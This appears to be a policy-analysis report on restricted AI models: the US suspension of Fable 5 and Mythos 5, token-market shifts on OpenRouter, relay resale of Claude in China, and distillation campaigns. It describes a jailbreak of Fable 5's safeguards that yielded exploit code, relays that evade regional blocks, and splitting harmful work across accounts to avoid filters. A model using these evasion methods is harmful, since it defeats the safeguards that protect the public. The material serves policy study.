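With these numbers, the defenders' speed matters much more than the adversaries' motivation. Doubling the adversary's rate lowers the chance of success by about six percentage points, while halving the speed of deployment lowers it by about 20. Even if no adversary found a substitute, defenders working at Commey's speed would miss a four-month deadline more than 40% of the time.

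Commey chose all of these inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from data, and his comparison of release policies depends heavily on them. In his main example, a defender-first window is the best policy, but only slightly better than immediately publishing the weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, publishing immediately with safeguards came first in 43.6%, a defender-first window in 31.3% and permanent restriction in 18.3%. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed considerably when Commey widened or narrowed the ranges of the inputs.

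His windows also end differently from Glasswing's. In his model, a window closes when the company publishes the weights. In June, Anthropic released only hosted access with stronger filters, so attackers had no unmonitored model of comparable ability until they could download one such as GLM-5.3.

### What the partners fixed

By June 2, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In its announcement that day, Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed, and described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. Fasano and colleagues looked back at the program in late September and again gave the number found.

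Huxiu reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. It also reports that the internet company Cloudflare scanned more than 50 of its main collections of code and found about 2,000 flaws, but Huxiu does not say how many Cloudflare repaired. The best-known repair fixed a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any server running OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. Anthropic's own researchers found the flaw and reported it to OpenBSD's maintainers. Willison traced the repair to a patch dated March 25, almost two weeks before Glasswing began.

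Those maintainers are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, was already spending hours a day on AI-assisted reports when Anthropic announced Glasswing, and he said many of them were very good. Giving 200 organizations a tool that finds flaws faster adds to the reports maintainers have to handle. Anthropic has responded by helping partners use Mythos to write patches as well as find flaws, and it gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks and prioritizes reports of flaws found with AI before passing them to people who can act on them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

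A patch keeps protecting the people who install it after the defenders' head start ends, no matter who obtains a similar model. Once GLM-5.3's weights came out, its users could also look for any flaws that were still unpatched.

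## The eighteen-day US suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off both versions for every customer, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. Unlike the withholding of Mythos Preview, the June order took away a model that people had just started using. Almost every other model on the market stayed available, so the suspension is a natural experiment in whether users who lose one model switch to another.

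### The order and its reversal

The order was a letter to Anthropic from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either version. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, "foreign person" meant anyone who was not a citizen or lawful resident of the United States, wherever they were. The order covered some of Anthropic's own employees.

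Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the national security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Business customers would also have struggled to separate users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a foreign employee might reach Fable 5 through a company's internal software without logging in to Anthropic.

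The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the order kept almost nobody from the ability that prompted it, because other models already had it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to.

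The legal basis was uncertain. The letter cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export, because the user never receives the program. The government could argue that AI is different because access to a model makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed, because existing rules do not treat showing a foreigner a compiled program as an export, even though people can sometimes reconstruct its source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

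On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on the evening of June 30, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Until July 7, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that date, they had to buy credits to use it.

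On June 26, in the last days of the suspension, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token* (Park, 2026) reports that about 20 organizations had access to the version called GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step toward a wider one within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complied but said, "I don't like the government picking winners and losers for access to AI." The restriction displaced no existing users, since GPT-5.6 had none, but it kept the newest American alternative from most of the people who had lost Fable 5.

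### How much traffic Anthropic lost

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, publishes how many tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) each model processes. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog article that uses these data, concludes that Anthropic lost market share during the suspension and that Z.ai's GLM models took most of it.

Anthropic's share of tokens in the article rose from 19.1% to 20.7% in the week Fable 5 came out, then fell to 17.7% and 17.6%. Its traffic fell less sharply. Multiplying each share by the article's total for that week gives about 4.6 trillion tokens before the launch, 6.0 trillion in launch week, then 5.7 and 5.6 trillion. Traffic in the last week of June was about 6% lower than in launch week, but about 23% higher than in the week before the launch.

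However, the article's totals are too low. *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑！全球前5中占4席，DeepSeek稳居第1；Claude跌出前5* (宋, 2026), part of a weekly series on OpenRouter's data in China's *National Business Daily*, gives a total of 36.1 trillion tokens for the first week of June. *18.42万亿Token！中国AI大模型周调用量连续七周领跑* (宋, 2026) gives 44.6 trillion for the next week. *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* (宋, 2026) gives 46.7 trillion for the first full week of the suspension, and the total did not change the week after.

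The blog article seems to have left out many smaller companies. The eight it lists make up 99.8% of its total in the first week, which leaves only 0.2% for Moonshot, Alibaba, Nvidia and others. Its volumes for individual companies look about right. For example, it implies that DeepSeek's models handled 8.1 trillion tokens in the third week, and 宋 reports 8.65 trillion. Dividing the article's volume for Anthropic by OpenRouter's full total therefore gives a better estimate of Anthropic's share.

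| Week in June (blog article) | Article's total, trillions of tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's volume, trillions | OpenRouter's full total, trillions | Anthropic's share of full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 36.1 | 12.7% |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 on, then off) | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 44.6 | 13.5% |
| 16–22 (off) | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 46.7 | 12.1% |
| 23–29 (off) | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 46.7 | 12.1% |

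The weeks in the two sources start a day apart, so the last column is approximate.

A company's share can fall because it handles less traffic or because others handle more. With the article's totals, Anthropic's share would have fallen to 18.8% even if its volume had stayed at 6.0 trillion, so other companies' growth explains about 1.9 of the 3.1 points it lost. With OpenRouter's full totals, their growth explains only about 0.6 of 1.4 points. The claim that most of the loss came from a growing market therefore holds only with the article's totals. Both sets of totals still point to a small loss.

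The comparison with launch week understates how much traffic the suspension took from Anthropic, because Fable 5 was available for only part of that week and might have become more popular. If Anthropic had kept 13.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, it would have handled about 6.3 trillion tokens in the last week of June, roughly 0.65 trillion more than it did. Nobody can observe how much further Fable 5 would have grown. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, researchers could have compared them with Americans who still had the model, but everyone lost it at once.

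Some of Fable 5's users probably moved to another Anthropic model. Traffic to Opus 4.8 rose by 36% in the first full week of the suspension, from 1.25 trillion tokens to 1.69 trillion, after rising by only 8% the week before. Opus 4.8 was less than a month old and still replacing Opus 4.7, so it would have gained some users anyway. But it was an obvious fallback for people who had been using Fable 5 through Anthropic.

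宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*, reports that traffic to American models fell by 26% in the week of June 22–28, but this drop is mostly an artifact of how the traffic was counted. The count includes only models in OpenRouter's top nine, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had just dropped off the list from ninth place. Leaving that model out could account for nearly all of the fall, even if people used it almost as much as before.

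### Why GLM-5.2 grew

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 17, five days after the order. In the last week of June, GLM models handled about 2.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, up from about 0.4 trillion in the week Fable 5 came out. The blog article's daily figures show that people were already using the older GLM-5.1, although the article puts GLM's earlier share at zero. The increase of about 1.9 trillion tokens is roughly three times the 0.65 trillion that Anthropic lost under the assumption above. Even if all of that lost usage had moved to GLM models, most of their growth must have come from somewhere else.

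The daily figures also suggest that the release of GLM-5.2 mattered more than the suspension. GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens on a typical day in early June, but 50 billion on Monday, June 15, the first working day without Fable 5. GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter the next day, and traffic to the two GLM models rose to 262 billion tokens that day and 600 billion on June 17. In Italy, by contrast, interest in VPNs had peaked on the first working day of the ChatGPT ban. Some of Fable 5's users may have been waiting for a better substitute than GLM-5.1, so the suspension could still have made GLM-5.2's launch more successful.

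According to the article's figures, OpenAI's weekly traffic rose by about 0.6 trillion tokens between launch week and the last week of June, and Xiaomi's rose by about 0.7 trillion. Xiaomi's gain could account for all of Anthropic's estimated loss, and OpenAI's for most of it, so market shares alone are not enough to determine where Fable 5's users went. In the first full week of the suspension, traffic to the Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine grew by only 2.1%, compared with 29.8% the week before.

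Chinese models had also been gaining for a long time, mainly on price. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic handled 72% of OpenRouter's traffic in June 2025 and 33% a year later. Among American companies using OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of traffic was 4.5% in the first half of 2025 and had been above 30% every week since early February 2026. According to the consultancy Sinolytics, a million tokens of output cost $0.28 from DeepSeek V4 Flash and $25 from Claude Opus 4.8. The same amount of output from Fable 5 cost $50. People who needed millions of routine answers had a strong reason to choose a cheap Chinese model whether or not Fable 5 was available.

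OpenRouter's users also probably switch models more readily than most customers, because they have signed up for a service that makes switching easy. The data leave out any use of Claude through Anthropic's own app or programming interface. According to TechNode, models in China alone were processing more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June, so OpenRouter's total for a week was about what those models processed in two and a quarter hours.

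Token counts also give little weight to expensive work. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that Anthropic handles about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but receives roughly half of customer spending there, so its average token brings in about seven times as much as an average token from other providers. Market shares measured in tokens would therefore change greatly if a developer moved a large volume of cheap work to DeepSeek, but hardly at all if a law firm lost its best model for a difficult case.

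### After Fable 5 returned

GLM-5.2's traffic rose by 22% in the week Fable 5 returned, to 2.58 trillion tokens, according to 宋 (2026), in *23.45万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续十周领跑，包揽榜单前六*. In late July, it was handling 495 billion tokens a day, or about 3.5 trillion a week, according to Tunguz (2026), in *Yeltsin in the AI Aisle*. Its traffic should have fallen after Fable 5 returned if developers had been using it only as a stand-in, so either the people who had switched to it stayed, or most of its users had never relied on Fable 5. The second explanation probably applies to more of its users, since GLM grew far more than Anthropic shrank.

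American companies kept moving toward Chinese models too. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the Chinese share of their traffic at about 60% in July, compared with the earlier weekly peak of 46% that Park reports. Companies may have learned from the suspension not to depend on American models, but price could explain the increase about as well, and the suspension cannot have caused the growth that came before it.

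By the autumn, any lasting effect of an 18-day suspension would have been very hard to detect. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in early December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026, mostly because AI agents send far more text than people do. The open-weight share rose from 31% to 78%, though customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. The June restrictions did not keep American models out of the top ranks. In mid-September, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Luna, part of the family whose release OpenAI had limited in June, as the most used model. No Anthropic model was in the top ten then, but Claude Opus 5.5 was eighth by early October, according to Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026).

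The suspension might also have produced an allure effect by advertising Fable 5 as a model so powerful that the government had banned it. It certainly drew attention. Anthropic's statement received 13.3 million views on X, and the post about the suspension on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, attracted more interest than the launch had three days earlier. But interest had faded by the time Fable 5 came back. The announcement of its return received just 60 points and 12 comments on Hacker News, and many users complained about the usage limits and the stricter filter.

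That is weak evidence against a large allure effect. Comments reflect what people want to argue about, and the new limits may have put off people who would otherwise have rushed to try the model. Extra desire could not have increased use of Fable 5 during the suspension, because the model ran only on servers that no longer accepted customers' requests. Forrester, a research firm, expected the direct loss of customers to be limited because businesses had had only 72 hours to build Fable 5 into their work. By contrast, Italians had used ChatGPT for four months before they lost access to it.

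### Governments and companies look for alternatives

Z.ai used the suspension to promote open-weight models. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on June 15, which Gordon links to the release of GLM-5.2. Another Chinese company, 360, launched Tulongfeng, a model its founder described as China's version of Mythos. Training a competitive model takes far longer than a few days, so neither company can have built its model in response to the order, which at most affected when they released their models and how they advertised them.

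Foreign governments had more reason to worry, since the order applied to both allies and adversaries. Institutions in Japan and South Korea had received access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and could now lose it without warning. Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean AI company Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" and urged the country to become as self-reliant as possible. But South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and Kim's company stood to gain from more support. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defenses. That would have reduced its dependence on Anthropic but not on the US government, which soon asked OpenAI to limit access as well.

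Two analysts whom Gordon interviewed expected wider effects. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research predicted that Middle Eastern countries would try to build their own models. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected governments and companies to consider Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada and Chinese open-weight models. Both spoke within four days of the order, before anyone could have changed a budget. The reactions to the June order are mostly statements and forecasts. If a government announced new spending after the order, beyond what it had already planned, that would be much better evidence that restriction drives independent development.

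Companies could respond more cheaply than governments by keeping a second model ready. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, warned against depending on one model from one provider. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advised businesses to check for export-control risks before buying. OpenRouter began offering a service that combines several models and advertised it as matching Fable 5 at half the price. The analyst Poe Zhao expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with developers sending some of their work to GLM-5.2 and keeping the rest where it was.

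These preparations could outlast the suspension even if few customers left Anthropic. A company that has already tested GLM-5.2 and connected it to its software can switch to it quickly the next time an American model becomes unavailable. In the break-even condition, this lowers *b*, the share of would-be users whom a restriction stops, for tasks that the backup model can do. Similarly, the VPNs that Instagram users in China installed in 2014 weakened the country's other website blocks, because they opened those sites too. But a backup model does not replace abilities that only the restricted model has, such as the hacking skills that led the government to approve Mythos 5's users one group at a time.

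## Resale of blocked American models in China

The June suspension cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 for eighteen days, but people in China have never been able to buy Claude from Anthropic, and OpenAI bars them from ChatGPT. Many use both anyway, through resellers who charge far less than the official price. Restricted goods normally cost more than legal ones, so the low price needs explaining before the trade can count as evidence for or against the block.

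### The regional blocks

Anthropic cites national security as its reason for not selling Claude in China. Anyone who opens an account needs a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. In a May 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, wrote that a Chinese company could get access through a subsidiary abroad until September 5, 2025. On that date, Anthropic cut off every organization more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates.

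In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which the company Persona checks, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to require this. Most users are never asked. Anthropic can require the check when an account shows signs of resale or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans accounts that fail, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

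China's rules also forbid the resale, because anyone who offers an AI service there must register it and pass a security assessment. But Qian found that the government had little interest in keeping developers away from American models, and small resellers rarely face punishment. The block therefore depends almost entirely on what American companies can enforce from abroad.

### Who supplies, sells and buys access

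Chinese developers buy most of this access from "transfer stations" (中转站), which are relay servers outside China. A relay forwards a customer's request to Claude under an account that the relay controls, then returns the answer. Anthropic sees the relay's account and location instead of the customer's. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. OpenRouter also forwards requests to other companies' models, but openly and under contract.

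Most people in the trade do only one or two of the jobs involved. Merchants collect accounts in bulk and sell them to relay operators, while others supply phone numbers, payment cards or verified identities. The relay operators pool the accounts, bill customers and replace accounts that Anthropic bans. Smaller resellers buy access wholesale and sell it at a markup on shopping sites such as Taobao. If Anthropic shuts down one operator, the merchants still have accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude, so another operator can soon take over.

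The customers include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies that build Claude into their own products. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that a relay company called CloseAI claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, though the claim may just be advertising. CloseAI also lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses, which suggests that it treats losing accounts as routine.

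### How large the market is

Sellers make little effort to hide. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to American models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. The same investigation put the number of sellers in the thousands or tens of thousands, according to Korean columnist 안's summary in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (2026). CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access had made more than 50,000 sales.

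The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning, and its count later passed 80,000, according to Markovic (2026) on the news site Help Net Security. The detailed findings describe only the first 10,867. The market did not necessarily grow sevenfold between the two counts, because further scanning would also have found relays that already existed.

Of the first 10,867 relays, 87% used the same free program. The program's GitHub page lists 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 businesses that sell access through relays and two that sell accounts. The relays were spread over 457 hosting networks, and no network hosted more than about 11% of them, so no single hosting company could shut down much of the trade.

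The number of servers doesn't show how many businesses or customers there are, because one seller can run many relays and some developers run one only for themselves. Team Cymru watched a cluster of 304 relays for eight days in late August and saw connections from more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay. At that rate, all 80,000 relays would serve roughly a million addresses. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since the cluster was not a random sample and a whole office may share one address.

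### Why access costs less than the official price

Relays usually charge about 1 yuan, or 14 cents, for Claude usage that would cost a dollar at Anthropic's list price, a discount of about 85%. Qian gives a range of discounts from 70% to 90% and mentions sellers who charge as little as 5% of the official price. A relay that paid the list price would lose money on every sale, so operators must pay less for access, deliver less than they promise or earn money in some other way. Chinese developers call the combination of these methods "one fish, three meals".

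Subscriptions are one cheap source of access. Claude's $200 monthly Max plan includes an allowance that would cost far more at pay-per-use prices. A relay can divide one plan among dozens of customers, who together use much more of the allowance than one person would. The plan costs the operator about 1,400 yuan, so an operator who charges 1 yuan per dollar of usage at list price breaks even after selling $1,400 of usage. If Anthropic bans the account halfway through the month, the operator must have sold that much in two weeks to avoid a loss.

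Account merchants also collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new API users. A relay can sell that credit for only 5 yuan, or about 70 cents, so collecting it is profitable only if a new account costs less than that. Identity checks should make this trade much less profitable. Qian cites an earlier trade in identities for the Worldcoin project, in which iris scans sold for less than $30. If a verified identity for Claude cost $30, it would wipe out the profit on a $5 credit but add only 15% to the cost of a $200 subscription. The checks may therefore have shifted the trade toward split subscriptions without making access much more expensive.

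Stolen access is cheaper still, costing the relay almost nothing. Some accounts run on stolen credit cards, and some relays use stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software bill AI use to the company's account. The loss falls on the card's owner, the bank, the company or Anthropic. Qian could not determine how much of the supply is stolen and how much comes from milder practices such as reselling unused allowances or educational discounts.

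Operators can also secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer ordered. A relay that sells Claude Opus 4.8 at a seventh of its $25 list price receives about $3.60 per million output tokens. If it sent the request to DeepSeek V4 Flash instead, at $0.28 per million, it would take in nearly 13 times what it paid.

Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security audited 17 relays and found that such swaps were widespread. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that on MedQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, the model that relays sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, while the real one scored 84% through Google's own service. Random guessing among four or five answers would score 20% to 25%. These scores cover a single model, so they don't measure how often customers who order Claude get something else, but Claude's high price gives operators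 a strong reason to swap it.

The customer's bill may also be higher than the advertised price suggests. When a relay moves a conversation between accounts, the customer loses the discount that providers give on text they have already processed. Some operators may also inflate the number of tokens they charge for. If a relay bills for twice as many tokens on a task, an 85% discount shrinks to 70%.

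The third "meal" is the customers' data. A relay can save every question and answer that passes through it. Records from coding agents are especially valuable for training other models because they contain real engineering problems and solutions that programmers have tested. Several Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access only attracts customers and that the real profit comes from the records, but in May she could not verify that operators were selling the records systematically.

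In its September report, Anthropic accused two Chinese AI companies of obtaining records of conversations with its models. It said SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from users reaching Claude through intermediaries. It said MiniMax used a shell company to run a relay that sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's, and inferred that the purpose was to collect training data. Neither case shows what the records sell for, so outsiders can't tell how much they subsidize the resale price. Split subscriptions and stolen accounts might be enough to explain why it is low.

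Because thousands of sellers compete, the price of Claude falls toward what access costs them, even though some Chinese customers might pay several times as much if they had to. The price, whether low or high, is therefore not evidence for or against an allure effect.

### How much of the trade the block explains

People also trade in stolen access where no regional block applies. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. People used the service to make deepfake images of others without their consent. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. A customer in Britain could have opened a legal account but would have had to pay for it and get around Microsoft's content rules. Anthropic describes hackers, at least one of them a French speaker, who used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack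 other organizations.

Ordinary customers also look for bargains. The security firm SOCRadar considers the risks of unofficial access highest in blocked countries such as China, Iran and Russia, but finds them wherever people want to cut costs. Willison (2026) listed three motives among buyers: cheap tokens, access from blocked regions and data for distillation. He thought the resale trade was mostly Chinese, which suggests that the block matters, because programmers in many other countries would also welcome an 85% discount. But the trade may appear mostly Chinese for other reasons. Team Cymru was looking for relays that serve China, and China's well-developed shopping and payment apps make small sales easy.

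Chinese sellers have offered Claude on Taobao since at least 2025. People can split a subscription to save money whether or not the provider blocks them. If Chinese customers share accounts just as often for paid services they can buy legally, the block explains less of the trade in shared accounts than critics of the block suppose.

Price probably explains much of how heavily people use the relays. Suppose that use is proportional to *P*^(−ε), where *P* is the price and ε measures how strongly customers respond to it. If the price rose from a seventh of the list price to the full list price, the share of use that would disappear is

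1 − 7^(−ε).

Swapped models and inflated bills make the true discount smaller than advertised, so the table also gives the result for a discount of only half.

| Response to price (ε) | Use that would disappear if the true discount is 85% | If the true discount is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (weak) | 39% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 29% |
| 1 (strong) | 86% | 50% |

Nobody has measured how strongly relay customers respond to price (ε). But unless they hardly respond at all, a large share of their use depends on the discount. The block stops customers who would pay full price from buying directly from Anthropic. If Anthropic lifted it, the company would win over some of them, but the relays would keep many of their other customers by continuing to charge less.

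The break-even condition assumes that people face the same price with and without a restriction, and discounted resale breaks this assumption. A student who would never pay Anthropic's price may use Claude every day at a seventh of it. Resale could therefore push use in China above what open sale would produce, even if the block made nobody want Claude more. The block would be responsible for this extra use only if it were the reason that cheap relays exist. Thieves and subscription splitters would still operate without the block, but it gives them a large group of customers who have no official alternative, and the trade may need those customers to operate on this scale.

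There are no figures for how many people in China would use Claude if it were sold openly there, so the data cannot show whether the block has increased its use. The size of the relay market also overstates how many people reach Claude, because some customers who order it unknowingly receive answers from GLM instead.

### Relays and distillation

Chinese AI companies also use the relays to distill Claude. On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Fortune (2026), the companies reached Claude through relay services that resell access to Western models. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made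 the distillation harder to detect.

CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that these exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train its R1 model. The volume alone does not show how much the companies' models improved. CNAS concedes that measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

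In a memo of April 23, the White House said that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models using tens of thousands of relay accounts. It promised to share information with AI companies, help develop defenses and explore ways to hold the foreign entities accountable.

The campaigns continued. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and gave exchange counts for five of them.

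| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

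Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi but received Claude's answers, which Moonshot saved as training material. Some of the requests contained Chinese police and surveillance data, which ended up on an American company's servers.

Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations, saying they had no basis in fact or law. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) accuses Washington of a double standard because it defends American companies' training on the world's writing as fair use. Fortune makes a similar comparison with the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. These objections concern whether distillation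 is wrong more than whether it happened.

The exchange counts come from Anthropic's own records, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. China's internet regulator also took the September accusations seriously enough to question all seven companies and then focus on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to 안's summary of The Information's reporting. 안 discloses that he helps MiniMax market its products in South Korea.

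The regional block is at most a secondary reason for these campaigns. Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit customers everywhere from using their models' answers to train competing ones, so a Chinese company would have to hide its purpose even if it could open accounts legally. American export controls also leave Chinese companies short of advanced chips, and CNAS treats distillation, like chip smuggling, as a way to make up for the shortage.

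But the block does make distillation easier to hide, because it pushes ordinary developers onto the relays, where a rival's requests can blend in with theirs. It also gives relay operators these developers' conversations, which the operators can sell for use in distillation. If the developers could buy directly from Anthropic, relays would have fewer conversations to sell, although some developers would probably still choose a relay for the discount. There is more evidence for this than for any other way the regional block might spread Claude's abilities.

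Stricter limits on particular models seem to have worked better. Anthropic wrote in September that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were never on public sale. It also reported that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Those two models had weaker protection. Zhipu was then preparing GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview's hacking abilities.

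### Whether each control creates its own evasion trade

Qian argues that every control has produced a business that defeats it. Rules that require a foreign phone number or a face create customers for people who sell them. Her examples include agents who travel to poorer countries and pay people to complete identity checks in person. Criminals can later use the same faces to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the people who sold them in legal trouble. She concludes that blocks rarely stop determined users but raise the cost of access, which makes workarounds profitable.

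The relays can also help people the block was not aimed at. Anthropic found one relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude for about an hour to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a laboratory with state ties. The work could have had a medical purpose, but Anthropic could not judge the customer's intentions because so many people shared the account. A China-based studio that ran fake dating profiles also relied on Chinese resellers. Over two weeks, the studio used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk with at least 25,000 people.

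Anthropic's filters can still block a dangerous request sent through a relay, because the relay hides who is asking but Claude has to read the request to answer it. However, a banned customer can come back through another account, and someone can spread a harmful project over many accounts so that no single request looks suspicious.

Qian's account is strong evidence that a trade in evading the controls exists and adapts, but much weaker evidence that the controls fail to reduce use. When China blocked Instagram, VPN downloads soared, yet the number of people posting on Instagram fell by almost half. Qian was also writing about a month after the identity checks began, too soon to tell how well they would work. If the checks were making accounts scarcer, relay prices should have risen after April, but her figures cover too short a period to show whether they did.

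For many customers, a relay is a poor replacement for an official account. The advertised price is lower, but the customer may get a different model, pay for extra tokens or lose access in the middle of a job when Anthropic bans the account. A student doing homework may not care, but a bank or chip designer would be handing its code to an unknown operator who may sell it, and one leak could cost more than years of official subscriptions. The block is therefore likely to keep out careful businesses much more effectively than hobbyists. It probably also stops few of the AI companies that Anthropic most wants to exclude, because they can afford thousands of accounts and have the skill to check which model they are getting.

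### Proposals to shut down the resellers

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) argues that Washington already has the tools to act against the resellers. Under a detailed plan that CNAS set out in June, the Commerce Department would put relay operators on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations it names. The Treasury would warn banks about payments to relays, and the Justice Department would seek help from the places that host them, especially Hong Kong and Singapore. CNAS also wants AI companies to share signs of suspicious activity, because a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each of them.

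A listing might not stop an American company from answering a relay's requests, because the Commerce Department has not treated use over the internet as an export. CNAS therefore recommends an emergency order barring American companies from serving designated foreign buyers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes first listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then sanctioning relay operators and individuals who took part in the campaigns, and finally cutting the companies off from the American financial system if they continue. It warns that China could retaliate by cutting exports of critical minerals, and that Chinese companies have set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

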